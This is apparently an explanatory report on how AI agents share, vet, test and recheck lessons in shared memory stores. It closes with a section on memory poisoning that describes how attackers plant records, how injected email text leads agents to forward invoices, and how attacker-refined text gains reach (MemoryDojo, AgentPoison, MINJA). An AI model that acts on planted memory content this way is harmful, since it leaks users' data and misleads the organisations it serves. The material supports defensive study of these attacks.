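With the values used for real data ($\varepsilon = 0.2$, $n = 100$ and $c = 0.8$), the chance of a shared mistake is 0.0004 if two sources are independent and 0.16 if one copies the other. A single shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by 400. A shared correct answer multiplies them by only 1.2, and a disagreement divides them by 5. If the chance of copying starts at 20 percent, one shared mistake raises it to 99 percent. Sources 1 and 2, by contrast, agree on three researchers and are right about all three. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015) put the chance that these two are independent at 92 percent in *Data Fusion*, using somewhat different settings.

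Finding shared mistakes requires knowing which answers are wrong, so the algorithm starts with a provisional guess at the right answers. It uses that guess to estimate who copied whom, gives copied answers less weight and votes again, repeating the process until the results stop changing.

The researchers tested the method on 24,364 book listings from 877 online bookshops and checked the results against the authors' names on the covers of 100 books. Majority voting found the correct list of authors for 71 percent of the books. Discounting copied listings raised this to 83 percent, and also accounting for each shop's accuracy and for similar spellings raised it to 89 percent. In a simulation where most sources were copiers, weighting sources by accuracy without looking for copies did worse than a plain vote, because sources that agreed with many copies looked accurate and their errors were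 given more weight. The confidence score in cq could go wrong in the same way.

The method is harder to use on agents' lessons. The bookshop test compared only pairs of shops that had at least ten books in common, but two agents may have written about only one or two of the same things. The simplest version also assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely, but models tend to make some mistakes more often than others, so two agents with the same misconception could look as if one had copied the other. This would do little harm when counting evidence, since their agreement isn't independent anyway.

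### Counting sources when agents read

Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to shared agent memory in *Beyond Memory Majority*. They describe a "false majority", in which records derived from one mistaken source outnumber the correct independent records. Searching for records similar to the question can make this worse, because it tends to return several versions of the same note.

Their system, CAMA, retrieves ten records and sorts them into up to six groups, each meant to represent one underlying source of evidence. A trained model does the sorting from the question, the texts and any recorded lineage. Lineage alone is not enough, since two notes from the same source may repeat each other on one question and add different information on another. CAMA averages the support within each group, so a source gains no influence by having more copies. It also estimates the number of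 independent sources:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j p_j^2}$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of the evidence that belongs to group $j$. For the five timeout records, both groups are fully present, so each has a share of one half and $N_{\text{eff}}$ is 2. When there are too few sources or the answer is still unclear, CAMA can search again with different words or follow a record back to its parent, up to three times.

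Lin and colleagues tested CAMA on three memory benchmarks to which they had added paraphrases and summaries of existing records. On one of them, MemoryAgentBench, they measured how often a system found the right answer when correlated records outnumbered the ones supporting it:

| System | Correct answers against a false majority |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 33.5% |
| Best competing system | 60.7% |
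| CAMA | 71.2% |
| CAMA without recorded lineage | 63.4% |
| CAMA without tracing records to their parents | 64.8% |
| CAMA without sorting records into groups | 48.2% |

Grouping the records mattered most, and lineage added about 8 points. CAMA used about 4.5 times as many tokens as plain retrieval, but only slightly more than majority voting. The researchers made the copies themselves and recorded their lineage, so the groups may be harder to identify in a real store. CAMA also works only when an agent asks a question, so the false majority stays in the store and can mislead agents that use a simpler search.

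### GovMem's promotion decision

GovMem, Qi and colleagues' policy, checks whether the observations behind a lesson are independent before the lesson enters the store. It groups similar observations into one candidate and records where each one came from. It then estimates how much independent support the candidate has. Observations that share a prompt, a tool, an earlier event or other context do not count as independent. Finally, GovMem looks for evidence against the candidate, checks its scope, and promotes it, rejects it or sends it for human review.

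Qi and colleagues tested several policies on 120 candidates from 79 recorded runs and reports in their own project. People labelled a candidate safe only if the evidence supported it, the support was independent or someone had verified it, the scope was clear, and storing it would not mislead a later agent. By this standard, 67 candidates were safe to promote and 53 were not. The published rates imply these counts:

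| Policy | Promoted | Unsafe among those promoted | Sent to review | Safe lessons promoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count repetitions | 120 | 53 (44.2%) | 0 | 67 |
| Count different sources | 110 | 44 (40.0%) | 0 | 66 |
| Count different sources and check scope | 105 | 39 (37.1%) | 5 | 66 |
| GovMem | 31 | 1 (3.2%) | 83 | 30 |
| Review all correlated claims | 61 | 2 (3.3%) | 59 | 59 |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 72 | 7 (9.7%) | 45 | 65 |

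GovMem reduced false promotion to 0.032, from 0.371 with source counting and scope checks. Most of the reduction came from handing the decision to people. GovMem's review burden was 0.692, and it promoted fewer than half of the safe lessons by itself.

A much simpler rule did about as well as GovMem. It sends every candidate lesson without independent support to a reviewer, and checks the sources and scope of the rest. It needed 24 fewer reviews, which would save four hours at ten minutes a review, and promoted 29 more safe lessons. It also promoted one more unsafe lesson, but a difference of one could easily be chance. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that GovMem does not beat the simpler rule, but suggest that GovMem's structured records may still be useful to organisations that want to automate more decisions later.

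The GPT-5.5 judge is a reasonable choice where mistakes do little harm. It needed 14 fewer reviews than the simple rule but let through five more unsafe lessons. The simple rule therefore took 28 extra minutes of review for each additional unsafe lesson it kept out, assuming the reviewers decided correctly. The extra review is worthwhile for an organisational store if a bad lesson takes 19 hours to repair, as in the timeout example, but it may not be for one user's notes.

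All these figures come from one project. GovMem promoted nine of the 35 candidate lessons that the researchers had held back for a final test. One of the nine was unsafe, and the uncertainty range for that rate is 0 to 37.5 percent.

The results on outside material were worse. The researchers picked 133 candidates from the records of two coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, for close human review. These included 11 that had passed automatic verification and 72 that GovMem's rule would have promoted but that already looked suspicious. The reviewers found none of the 133 safe to promote automatically. They rejected 114, including all 11 that had passed verification, and marked the other 19 as needing further review.

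Many of the rejected candidates contained no lesson. Some were routine output from a testing program, which the verification check had wrongly counted as proof that the claim was correct. Others were lists of files, accounts of failed edits or an agent's comments on a single bug. Independent repetition would not have made these useful. The researchers had chosen the candidates because they were risky or borderline, so some lessons from outside projects may still be safe. But the result does show that an earlier pilot was too encouraging. In that pilot, which used labels produced partly by software, GovMem's rule had promoted no unsafe lessons from the same two agents.

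Human review was not very consistent either. Two people first labelled the 133 candidates separately and chose the same label for only 78. Most of their disagreements were about whether to reject a candidate or examine it further, and they never both called the same candidate safe.

### Two meanings of "false promotion"

Qi and colleagues planned but did not run an experiment on whether false lessons harm later work. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* comes closer to testing this with the Correlated Promotion Benchmark, which follows a claim from its source into a shared store and then to the agent that reads it.

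Both papers report a "false promotion" rate, but the rates cannot be compared directly because they are calculated differently. GovMem's rate is the share of promoted lessons that were unsafe. The benchmark's rate is the share of candidates the policy should have withheld that were promoted. In Qi and colleagues' test, the rule that counted sources and checked scope promoted 39 unsafe lessons, which is 37 percent of the 105 lessons it promoted but 74 percent of the 53 it should have withheld.

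The first part of the benchmark has 400 test cases, each with a fixed correct decision. Claude Opus 5, acting as a judge, promoted 7.7 percent of the candidates it should have withheld, while three smaller models promoted 23 to 29 percent. This was mainly because Claude was more cautious. It kept 54 percent of all candidates private and made the correct decision in only 41 percent of cases, slightly less often than the smaller models. Two simple statistical models trained on similar cases made the correct decision in about 65 percent, so the evidence contained useful information that the judges missed.

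### Six agents and a shared store

The second part of the benchmark runs a team of six agents for six rounds. In each round, agents read their assigned documents and the claims in the shared store, then propose new claims. The policy can promote a claim, ask for more evidence, keep the claim private or abstain. Only promoted claims enter the store, where every agent can read them from the next round. At the end, another agent, the consumer, answers a question using only the store.

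The researchers invented all the facts, such as who had become head of a county board, so they knew which claims were true and which documents were copies. They ran 100 versions with each of four models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5.

When the store held one false claim and no true claim to contradict it, the consumer repeated the false claim in 97 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the model. The consumer was told to use only the shared store, so these rates partly measure how well it follows instructions. But an agent that looks up an unfamiliar company setting may also have only the store to rely on. When the store also held a true claim, only 15 percent of answers gave the false value alone, and another 29 percent gave both values. The true claim offered less protection when there were three or more false claims, though there were only 24 such cases.

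The table shows how the main policies performed, as a range across the four models:

| Policy | False claims admitted | True claims admitted | False answers | Correct answers, where a true value existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 100% | 100% | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| Majority vote | 11–100% | 10–96% | 34–45% | 62–77% |
| Model as judge | 33–100% | 32–100% | 19–45% | 40–78% |
| Copy detection with two sources required | 12–31% | 5–13% | 11–18% | 17% |
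| Trust authoritative source types | 12–16% | 13–48% | 6–9% | 58–65% |

Voting gave little protection. With Llama, it blocked 89 percent of false claims, yet the consumer still gave a false answer in 45 percent of cases, almost as often as under a policy that admitted everything. The Llama agents kept proposing the same false claim in different words, and a single admitted version was enough to mislead the consumer.

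The results depended on which model acted as judge. Qwen admitted every claim. Claude and Llama admitted fewer than half of the false claims, but they also rejected most of the true ones.

Copy detection reduced false answers, but the consumer could then seldom answer correctly. The rule merged nearly identical texts and then required two separate sources. Most true claims did not have two, so the rule rejected an even larger share of true claims than of false ones. A version of Dong and colleagues' method made the same decisions with three of the four models, because both rules used the same test for nearly identical text. Even unintentional rewording could easily defeat that test. The rule blocked every word-for-word copy of a false claim, but when the copy was reworded, the consumer gave the false answer in 68 percent of cases.

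The most successful policy promoted a claim if a recent authoritative document, such as an official register, supported it and nothing contradicted it. This kept false answers below 10 percent while the consumer still answered most questions correctly. But the policy relied on labels for the type of source and had no way to check them. It blocked reworded copies of a false claim every time they were labelled "web text", but false answers rose to 70 percent when such copies were labelled as register documents. Such a rule is only as reliable as whoever assigns the labels, so a company should not let agents label their own sources as authoritative.

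The researchers also tested parts of two published memory systems. Mem0, a memory layer that merges related entries, merged 86 percent of admitted claims with Llama and 67 percent with Gemma. But false beliefs remained in the store about as often as before, because Mem0 mostly combined repeated false claims into a single false entry. A-MemGuard, a defence against memory poisoning, compares a candidate with its cited sources and similar stored claims. It rejected 18 percent of false claims with Llama and at most 1 percent with the other models. The false claims agreed with the documents they cited, so a consistency check had no conflict to detect. With Claude, A-MemGuard withheld about a third of the true claims and none of the false ones.

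### What happened when agents stopped reading the store

If agents repeat what they read in a shared store, the store can itself create agreement. To measure this, the researchers reran 60 versions with Qwen and Claude. They admitted every claim but stopped the six agents from reading the store. The consumer could still read it.

| | Claude, reading | Claude, not reading | Qwen, reading | Qwen, not reading |
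|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims proposed per run | 8.3 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| False claims stored in all 60 runs | 28 | 27 | 33 | 33 |
| False answers | 27% | 23% | 30% | 25% |

Without reading the store, Claude made nearly three quarters fewer claims, but almost none of the lost claims were false. The false claims had come from the documents, and reading the store had mainly led Claude to add claims that built on or agreed with existing ones. With Qwen, reading the store made little difference.

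The extra agreement could still do harm. The policy admitted every claim, whether or not other agents supported it. If a policy required a minimum number of supporters, the same repetition might get a false claim admitted, but the researchers did not test that. Six rounds may also be too few for errors to spread into new lessons.

### Independent sources can still be wrong

The researchers gave one version of the copy-detection rule perfect knowledge of which documents were copies. They then compared it with other rules on true and false claims, each of which came with a second document that was a word-for-word copy, a reworded copy or an independent restatement. The table shows how often each rule admitted the claim:

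| Rule | Exact copy: false / true | Reworded copy: false / true | Independent source: false / true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy detection by similar wording | 0% / 0% | 72% / 100% | 90% / 100% |
| Copy detection by similar meaning | 0% / 0% | 10% / 15% | 95% / 95% |
| Perfect knowledge of copying | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 95% / 90% |
| Trust authoritative source types | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 95% / 100% |

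Perfect knowledge of who copied whom solved the problem of rewording, but it did not separate true claims from false ones, because it establishes only how many independent sources a claim has. The rule rejected true claims whenever the second document was a copy, because one source was not enough. It admitted nearly all false claims that two independent documents supported.

The researchers chose how many of the independently supported claims would be false, so the 95 percent does not estimate how often independent agents agree on something untrue. Two independent sources that agree are still better evidence than one if each is usually right. A subset of 83 candidates from Qi and colleagues gives a more natural comparison, though a small one. People judged 7 of the 46 candidates with independent support unsafe to store, or 15 percent, compared with about 31 of the 37 whose support was correlated,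 doubtful or unknown. Independent support was a useful sign, but it did not guarantee that a candidate was safe to store.

Independent support for a lesson also doesn't establish where the lesson applies. Records A and D both came from real tests, but neither agent had tested the checkout team's database.

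## How can a lesson be tested before agents rely on it?

A company can test a lesson by trying it on new tasks, counting how often it works, or having agents compare it with its source just before they use it. These tests can expose a mistake that all of the lesson's supporters share, and some can show where the lesson stops applying. Few memory systems run them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with persistent memory, found that validation between writing a record and using it was "barely a stage at all", and that most work on the problem relied on filtering search results.

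### Why workflows are easier to test than facts

A workflow implies that a task will succeed if an agent follows the steps. To test the reporting team's workflow, someone can run it with the 30-second timeout and see whether it produces a complete report. The test requires a safe place to run the workflow, such as a copy of the database, and a verifier, which is a program that checks the result.

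Many facts, including people's preferences and the reasons behind old decisions, lead to no such prediction. At the company that lowered its mismatch limit from EUR 250 to EUR 100, an agent with an old copy of the rule would accept an invoice with a EUR 200 mismatch without any error message. Reading the current policy would reveal the mistake, but processing more invoices would not.

An agent can often check a fact about a running system by looking at the system itself. *Grounding Agent Memory* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a curator, an agent that updates the memory store after another agent has finished a task. The curator proposes a lesson, uses read-only tools to check whatever is uncertain about it, and then saves, narrows or drops it. In the timeout example, the curator could measure how long the reporting database and the company's other databases take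 to answer, and find that the others don't need 30 seconds.

The researchers tested the curator on 40 questions about a database whose structure changed without notice after question 20. The agent answered 39 percent correctly without memory, 70 percent with memory, and 73 percent when the curator also checked the lessons. The margins of error, 16 points for unchecked memory and 5 points for checked memory, are too wide to show that checking the lessons improved accuracy. The agent's work cost $3.38 without memory, $1.99 with memory, and $1.68 with checked lessons, not counting the curator's own cost. A curator also needs permission to read the system a lesson describes. Without access to the payment database, it cannot find out whether the timeout lesson applies there.

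### Trying to prove a lesson wrong

Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, treat each lesson as a hypothesis and look for cases where it fails. In their system, falsification-gated self-evolution, a model first writes the lesson in four parts: the condition for using it, the change in behaviour, the expected effect and the verifier that will check the result. One lesson about booking flights applies only if the customer wants a round trip and has given both dates. The agent should then select round-trip mode and fill in both dates before searching, and the verifier checks the booking database afterwards.

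The system then compares the agent's results with and without the lesson on 40 probe tasks, before the lesson enters the store:

| Probe tasks | Number | How the system chooses them | What the lesson must achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 8 | They meet the lesson's condition but differ from the original task | Raise the average score by at least 3 points out of 100 |
| Falsification | 16 | They are near or just outside the limits of the condition, look similar but need different behaviour, or resemble tasks the agent could already do | Fail on no more than 5 percent |
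| Regression | 16 | The agent could already do them | Lower the average score by no more than 1 point |

One failure in 16 is already 6 percent, so in a single round of testing a lesson has to pass every falsification task.

In one run, the system tested 380 candidates and accepted 104. Another 101 helped enough on the target tasks but did too much damage elsewhere. On average, these failed 23 percent of the falsification tasks and lowered scores on the regression tasks by about 5 points. All 101 would have passed a test that measured only improvement on similar tasks.

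Some lessons of this kind are right but too broad. The system can narrow a lesson's condition once, if doing so would separate the cases where the lesson helps from those where it fails. One lesson, from a task about rescheduling a calendar event, was to edit the existing event whenever a request mentioned "reschedule". It raised scores on the target tasks by 10.4 points but failed 3 of the 16 falsification tasks, because the agent also applied it when the user wanted to add a second event, cancel one or change only a reminder. The system narrowed the condition to requests that explicitly ask for a new time and match exactly one event. The narrowed lesson kept 73 percent of the benefit and failed none of the falsification tasks, and the damage on regression tasks fell from 2.7 points to 0.8.

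Tang and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. They counted an accepted lesson as harmful if it lowered scores on a separate set of tasks:

| Version | Success on WebArena | Harmful lessons among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 39.8% | 3.6% |
| No narrowing of conditions | 37.1% | 4.4% |
| No regression tasks | 38.2% | 8.1% |
| A language model's opinion instead of verifiers | 36.7% | 9.4% |
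| No falsification tasks | 37.4% | 10.6% |
| Free-form notes instead of four-part lessons | 35.6% | 11.3% |

Writing lessons with their conditions stated mattered at least as much as any single group of tests. "Our Postgres needs a 30-second timeout", for example, states no condition. The finding fits a smaller study in the same paper, in which broad lessons did more damage than specific ones.

### What probe tasks cost and miss

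Testing a lesson on 40 tasks, with and without its advice, can take 80 attempts. The versions of the system that best balanced benefit and harm typically needed 20 to 40 verifier calls per candidate lesson. Since the system accepted only about one candidate in four, 40 calls per candidate would mean nearly 150 calls per accepted lesson. Choosing the tasks well can reduce the number of calls needed. With a budget of eight probes, tasks that the system had picked to make the lesson fail exposed roughly twice as many harmful lessons as randomly chosen tasks did.

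Sixteen tasks are also too few to rule out occasional failures. A lesson that fails on 10 percent of similar tasks has a 19 percent chance of passing all 16. To be 95 percent confident that a lesson fails less than 5 percent of the time, a company would need 59 passes in a row, and the result would apply only to tasks like the ones it had tested.

The timeout lesson could pass testing for this reason. Suppose the company tries it on the checkout team's payment page before promoting it. If every test payment goes through normally, each takes much less than 5 seconds, so a 30-second limit changes nothing and the lesson passes. Only a test with a stuck payment would reveal the problem, so whoever designs the tests needs some idea of how the lesson could go wrong.

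The verifier can be wrong too. Tang and colleagues used WebArena's own graders, and Song and colleagues found that these graders accepted some empty replies as correct. A lesson that encouraged an agent to give up early could look useful under such a grader. The system also excludes tasks that no verifier can judge, which rules out much of what a company might want its agents to learn, such as how to word a reply to an angry customer.

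### Counting successes with the Wilson bound

A company can use the results of agents' ordinary work instead of running separate tests. *MemCo* describes a system of the same name that does this. Each agent keeps its own records, and the system rewrites the reusable ones in general terms, replacing particular objects with roles. For example, "Clean the soap in the basin and put it in the vanity" becomes "find a water source, clean the object and put it in its destination". Details such as the kettle's location stay in the agent's own store.

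If records from several agents then have exactly the same conditions, steps and outcome, the system treats them as one candidate and adds up the evidence. Each episode (one attempt at a task) counts at most once for or against the candidate, however often the agent repeated the step.

As with the votes in SAP's system, a plain percentage would mislead when there is little evidence: a workflow that had worked in 3 episodes out of 3 would beat one that had worked in 27 out of 30. MemCo instead uses the Wilson lower bound, a cautious estimate of the true success rate that Edwin Wilson published in 1927 (he has no connection with the Wilson who proposed cq):

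$$W = \frac{np + \frac{z^2}{2} - z\sqrt{np(1-p) + \frac{z^2}{4}}}{n + z^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of episodes, $p$ is the share that support the candidate, and $z$ sets how cautious the estimate is. A two-sided 95 percent confidence interval uses $z = 1.96$. For 3 successes in 3 episodes, the formula reduces to $3/(3 + 3.84)$, or 0.44. For 27 in 30, it gives $(27 + 1.92 - 3.75)/(30 + 3.84)$, or 0.74, so the workflow with more evidence now ranks higher.

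MemCo needs only a lower limit, for which 95 percent confidence corresponds to $z = 1.645$, and promotes a candidate if the result is at least 0.35:

| Supporting episodes | Bound with $z = 1.96$ | Bound in MemCo | Does MemCo promote it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.21 | 0.27 | No |
| 2 of 2 | 0.34 | 0.43 | Yes |
| 2 of 3 | 0.21 | 0.25 | No |
| 3 of 3 | 0.44 | 0.53 | Yes |
| 15 of 30 | 0.33 | 0.36 | Yes |
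| 27 of 30 | 0.74 | 0.77 | Yes |

The system recalculates the bound as evidence comes in and removes any lesson that falls below the threshold. A workflow that enters the shared store after two successes leaves it if the third episode goes badly. But the threshold is low enough that a workflow with 15 successes in 30 episodes can stay in the store, even though half of the evidence is against it. A company would probably want a higher threshold for lessons that all of its agents can read.

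The bound also assumes that the episodes are independent, and *MemCo* acknowledges that counting each one once does not make them so. Thirty reports from one database share whatever is unusual about that database. By the formula Kohli used for correlated judges, 30 episodes with a correlation of 0.3 count as only about 3 independent ones. A workflow that succeeded in 27 of the 30 would then score about 0.44 instead of 0.77.

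Another weakness is that an agent can use a lesson but succeed for other reasons, as the reporting team's agents did after the June upgrade. Tang and colleagues' method runs the task both with and without the lesson, so it would show that the timeout lesson no longer helps.

### How well MemCo works

The most relevant test of MemCo used ALFWorld, the simulation of household tasks. Four agents each learned from 100 tasks in one kind of room, such as kitchens or bathrooms, and then attempted tasks in all four kinds. The table gives their success in homes with layouts that had not appeared in the training tasks:

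| Model | No memory store | Best competing system | MemCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46.3% | 57.7% | 82.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.7% | 49.3% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.7% | 87.2% | 97.5% |

Across these and other tests, MemCo had the highest accuracy in 10 of 12 comparisons. Sharing records contributed to this. In one comparison with Qwen3-32B, agents succeeded in 89.6 percent of attempts in new layouts with only their own records, and in 97.9 percent when they also had the shared ones.

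The Wilson bound contributed much less. When the researchers replaced it with the plain share of supporting episodes, the shared store grew from 426 to 736 lessons. Success fell from 97.4 to 95.1 percent in familiar layouts (7 fewer successes in 308 attempts) and from 97.9 to 96.4 percent in new ones (4 fewer in 280). These differences are small and come from one set of memories, so they could be luck. Moving the threshold between 0.25 and 0.50 changed success by at most 1.3 points. At 0.25, a single good episode is enough for promotion, and the store held 735 lessons. Most of the 309 lessons removed by raising the threshold to 0.35 had therefore probably worked only once, and keeping them did little harm.

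It mattered more that lessons suited what the agent was doing, because a good success record alone did not make a lesson useful at a particular moment. MemCo normally picks a few records that match the agent's goal, surroundings and progress. When the researchers instead gave agents five of their own records and five shared ones every time, their success rate fell to 86.7 percent in familiar layouts and 81.8 percent in new ones.

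Counting successes adds little work because the agents would have done the tasks anyway. But it is slow for rare tasks, and it needs a clear signal of success or failure, which the benchmarks provide but office work often lacks. MemCo also combines only records that match exactly, so if two agents describe the same condition differently, their separate records may each have too little evidence. And agents have to fail at real work before a bad lesson is removed.

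### Rechecking a claim when an agent reads it

A lesson can become outdated after it passes a test, so some systems check it again when an agent is about to use it. The code-hosting company GitHub does this in its coding assistant, Copilot, where every memory about a program cites the lines of code that support it. GitHub (2026) also considered a separate service to keep the memory store in order, but judged that it would be complex and expensive, and that agents would still have to resolve conflicts when reading from the store.

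In GitHub's example, Copilot reviews a change and notices that the same version number appears in three files. It stores a memory that the three numbers must match, citing the file and line where each appears. When another agent later starts work on the program, it receives the most recent memories and has instructions to check the cited lines before relying on a memory. If the lines are missing or contradict the memory, the agent should store a corrected version. If the lines support the memory and it is useful, the agent should save it again with a new date. Copilot deletes memories that go unused for 28 days, according to GitHub's documentation.

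Each check takes a few read operations, and the checks caused no significant delay in GitHub's tests. GitHub also compared developers with and without the memory feature. Developers accepted 90 percent of the coding agent's proposed changes with memory and 83 percent without it. Positive feedback on Copilot's review comments was 77 percent with memory and 75 percent without. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but they measure the effect of the whole memory feature. GitHub did not compare memory with and without the recheck.

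GitHub tested the recheck by planting false memories. These contradicted the code, and their citations pointed to lines that were irrelevant or did not exist. The agents found and corrected the errors every time, though GitHub does not say how many cases it tried. The errors were also fairly easy to catch, since anyone who checked the citations could see that they did not support the claims.

A false conclusion with a genuine citation would be harder to catch. Opening the three files confirms that the version numbers match today, but not that a mismatch would break anything. An agent's mistake can even become evidence for a false memory. Once the checkout agent has wrongly set the payment page's timeout to 30 seconds, another agent can store the memory that payments need a 30-second timeout and cite the settings file. Every later check of the citation will find the number 30 in that file.

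Copilot also stores developers' personal preferences, which it cannot check against code. For these, the documentation says only that it uses its "best judgment".

### Which memories should an agent recheck?

Copilot can check every memory it uses because each check means reading a few lines. If the source is a long report or a slow database, an agent may have to choose which memories to check. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave agents six memories about a business and let them look up the sources of two. One memory warned against repeating a discount because the business had lost customers because of it. In half the cases, a newer record had withdrawn the warning, and an agent would see this if it looked up the source.

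The agents looked up that source about 20 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent when the same memory did not contain the warning. A firm rule seems to have made checking feel unnecessary. The agents still followed the warning in 116 of the 150 cases where it was out of date. When Nakayashiki replaced one of their two choices with the right source, decisions that agreed with the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150.

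That remedy requires knowing in advance which memory is out of date. A more practical remedy was telling agents to prioritise memories that set a limit on one of their options. This worked almost as well in a similar experiment, but the outdated limit in that experiment ruled out the most tempting option, so the instruction may help less elsewhere. Agents also did better when allowed four checks instead of two, looking up the right source 89 percent of the time.

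Checks by a language model take time as well. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) reports that retrieval took 16 to 18 seconds when a model reranked or verified the results, and about 2 seconds with a simple filter that removes facts marked as replaced. But the filter works only if the newer fact is in the store. After the June upgrade, it would keep letting the 30-second timeout through until an agent recorded the change.

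*When Evidence Changes* (2026) describes PlanFence, a system that reduces the number of checks by focusing on actions with outside effects. An agent's plan must cite the memories it relies on, and before such an action the system checks only the cited memories that could affect it. The checkout agent could read the timeout lesson freely while planning, but the system would check the lesson before the agent changed the payment page. If the check is incomplete, the system blocks the action or makes the agent plan again.

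Sometimes an agent doesn't need a stored lesson. In the experiments in *When Evidence Changes*, rereading the current source records cost less than using any of the memory systems when the records were short. For a one-page policy or a small settings file, reading the original each time may be cheaper than storing a lesson about it and repeatedly checking that the lesson is still true.

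## How can manipulation spread through shared memory?

Someone who wants to mislead a company's agents can plant a record in a shared store and wait for other agents to read it, which is also how an honest mistake spreads. Planted content, such as a false fact or a harmful instruction, affects whichever agents retrieve it. A self-spreading goal also makes the agents that adopt it try to pass it on. In recent tests, planted content affected later work in all five memory systems tested. Harmful goals spread among some models but not others, and a short warning stopped almost all of the spread.

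### Three ways in

Memory poisoning means deliberately getting false or harmful content stored so that it influences agents later. The most direct route is through a hostile person or agent with permission to write to the store. If all 200 of the company's agents can write to the organisational store, an attacker needs to control only one. Stricter write permissions help, but an attacker without write access can sometimes get an agent to store the content just by sending the agent requests.

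The second way manipulation can enter shared memory is through outside material. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely says the user prefers to have invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory might save the preference and forward every later invoice too, long after the email has left its context window. The attacker never accesses the memory store directly, and the agent that writes the record has no hostile intent.

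The third is a contributor that has long been reliable and then stops being so. An attacker may take over its account, or its operator may change its model or instructions. An admission policy that relies on a contributor's past lessons will then be most lenient when it needs to be strict. Trusting authoritative documents had a similar weakness in the benchmark with six agents, where it worked until a false claim was labelled as authoritative.

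Prompt injection normally loses its effect when the session ends, but once an agent has stored the text, the memory system can retrieve it in later sessions. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, point out that checking a single session cannot reveal the whole attack. In the first session, the agent saves a note that may look harmless. Weeks later, it acts on what appears to be its own experience. Storage can also make the content more convincing. In one experiment the survey covers, agents' notes sometimes stated a user's claim more confidently than the user had.

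According to Lin and colleagues, AgentPoison (2024) had a success rate of at least 80 percent after poisoning less than 0.1 percent of the stored material. In 2025, MINJA planted records through ordinary requests to an agent, and MemoryGraft planted workflows that looked like past successes.

### How far one planted text reaches

In each MemoryDojo run, one agent works through a series of tasks, such as handling email, booking travel or making bank payments, in separate sessions. Yang and colleagues plant one text in something the agent reads in the first session, then do not intervene again.

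They measure reach in two ways. Behavioural reach is the share of runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted in at least one later task. Task-level reach is the share of all later tasks in which it does so. Neither measure includes the session in which the agent first reads the text. If the attacker influences one of ten later tasks in one run and none of the ten in another, behavioural reach is 50 percent and task-level reach is 5 percent.

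The main test used 93 series of tasks, each within one area of work, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the model. The last two columns show what happened after another model had improved the planted text for each memory system, using feedback from practice runs:

| Memory system | Stored at least part of the text | Retrieved it in later tasks | Behavioural reach | Task-level reach | Behavioural reach, improved text | Task-level reach, improved text |
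|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 45.70% | 21.02% | 71.0% | 44.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 38.7% | 20.4% | 66.7% | 29.8% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 24.7% | 7.8% | 30.1% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 16.7% | 15.3% | 50.5% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 14.5% | 7.9% | 39.8% | 21.0% |

Four of the five systems almost always stored the text, so those four differed mainly in what they returned. A-MEM searches its notes on whole sessions, and Memora can follow links from a fact back to the original episode, so both often returned the planted text. Graphiti also keeps the episode, but its search returns short facts about how things are related. In one banking run, Graphiti stored the planted text word for word, but the facts it returned did not include it. Mem0 offered some protection at the storage stage, because it reduces each session to a list of facts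 and stores only those.

Retrieving the original text had more mixed results in this test. It helps an agent check where a lesson came from, but it also shows the model an attacker's exact words again.

The results for Letta show why one measure of reach is not enough. The original attack took hold in only one run in six but affected 15 percent of all later tasks, so it probably affected most tasks in the runs where it took hold. Letta adds its core memory to the context for every task. In longer runs of up to 60 sessions, the attack faded in the other four systems but continued to affect about 15 percent of tasks in Letta.

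The improved text was sometimes less effective at first. In 10 percent of runs with Mem0, the agent obeyed it in the session where it first read it, compared with 21 percent for the original text. However, behavioural reach rose from 14.5 to 39.8 percent. A company that tested only the first session would have wrongly concluded that the improved text was safer.

Planted content also spread into later records, as honest mistakes can. With the original planted text, about 40 percent of A-MEM's affected retrievals included a record that the system had written or changed in a later session, compared with 63 percent with the improved text.

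The attack was weaker when the researchers first loaded about 48 ordinary conversations into memory, so that the planted text had to compete with many other records. Task-level reach was at most 5.3 percent, and Letta's fell to zero, but the attack still succeeded at least once in 45 percent of Memora's runs. A low rate per task can add up in an organisational store. If 200 agents each did ten tasks a day, a 5 percent rate would mean 100 affected tasks a day.

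That calculation goes beyond what MemoryDojo tested, since each run had one agent with its own memory. A second agent reading the same store would be in much the same position as the first agent in a new session, but it might do different work. In runs that mixed several areas of work, the attack reached tasks outside its target area in four of the five systems, though less often than tasks inside it. Agents on other teams may therefore be harder to reach than the agents an attacker targets.

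### Checks at every step

A-MemGuard compares each record with similar ones to catch planted content, but it rejected few false claims in the benchmark with six agents. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how a record moves. It uses the term "memory link" for the connection that forms when an agent writes a record, retrieves it, promotes it to a shared store or reuses another agent's record. The system has a check at each of these four points.

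The first three checks use a risk score between 0 and 1, which the system calculates from eight signals using fixed rules and no language model. Signals about where the record came from and how it has moved between agents make up 44 percent of the score. Most of the rest depends on the record's wording, such as whether it includes a claim that it is accurate or an instruction about which answer to choose. The fourth check is whether the record is still active and the agent asking for it has access.

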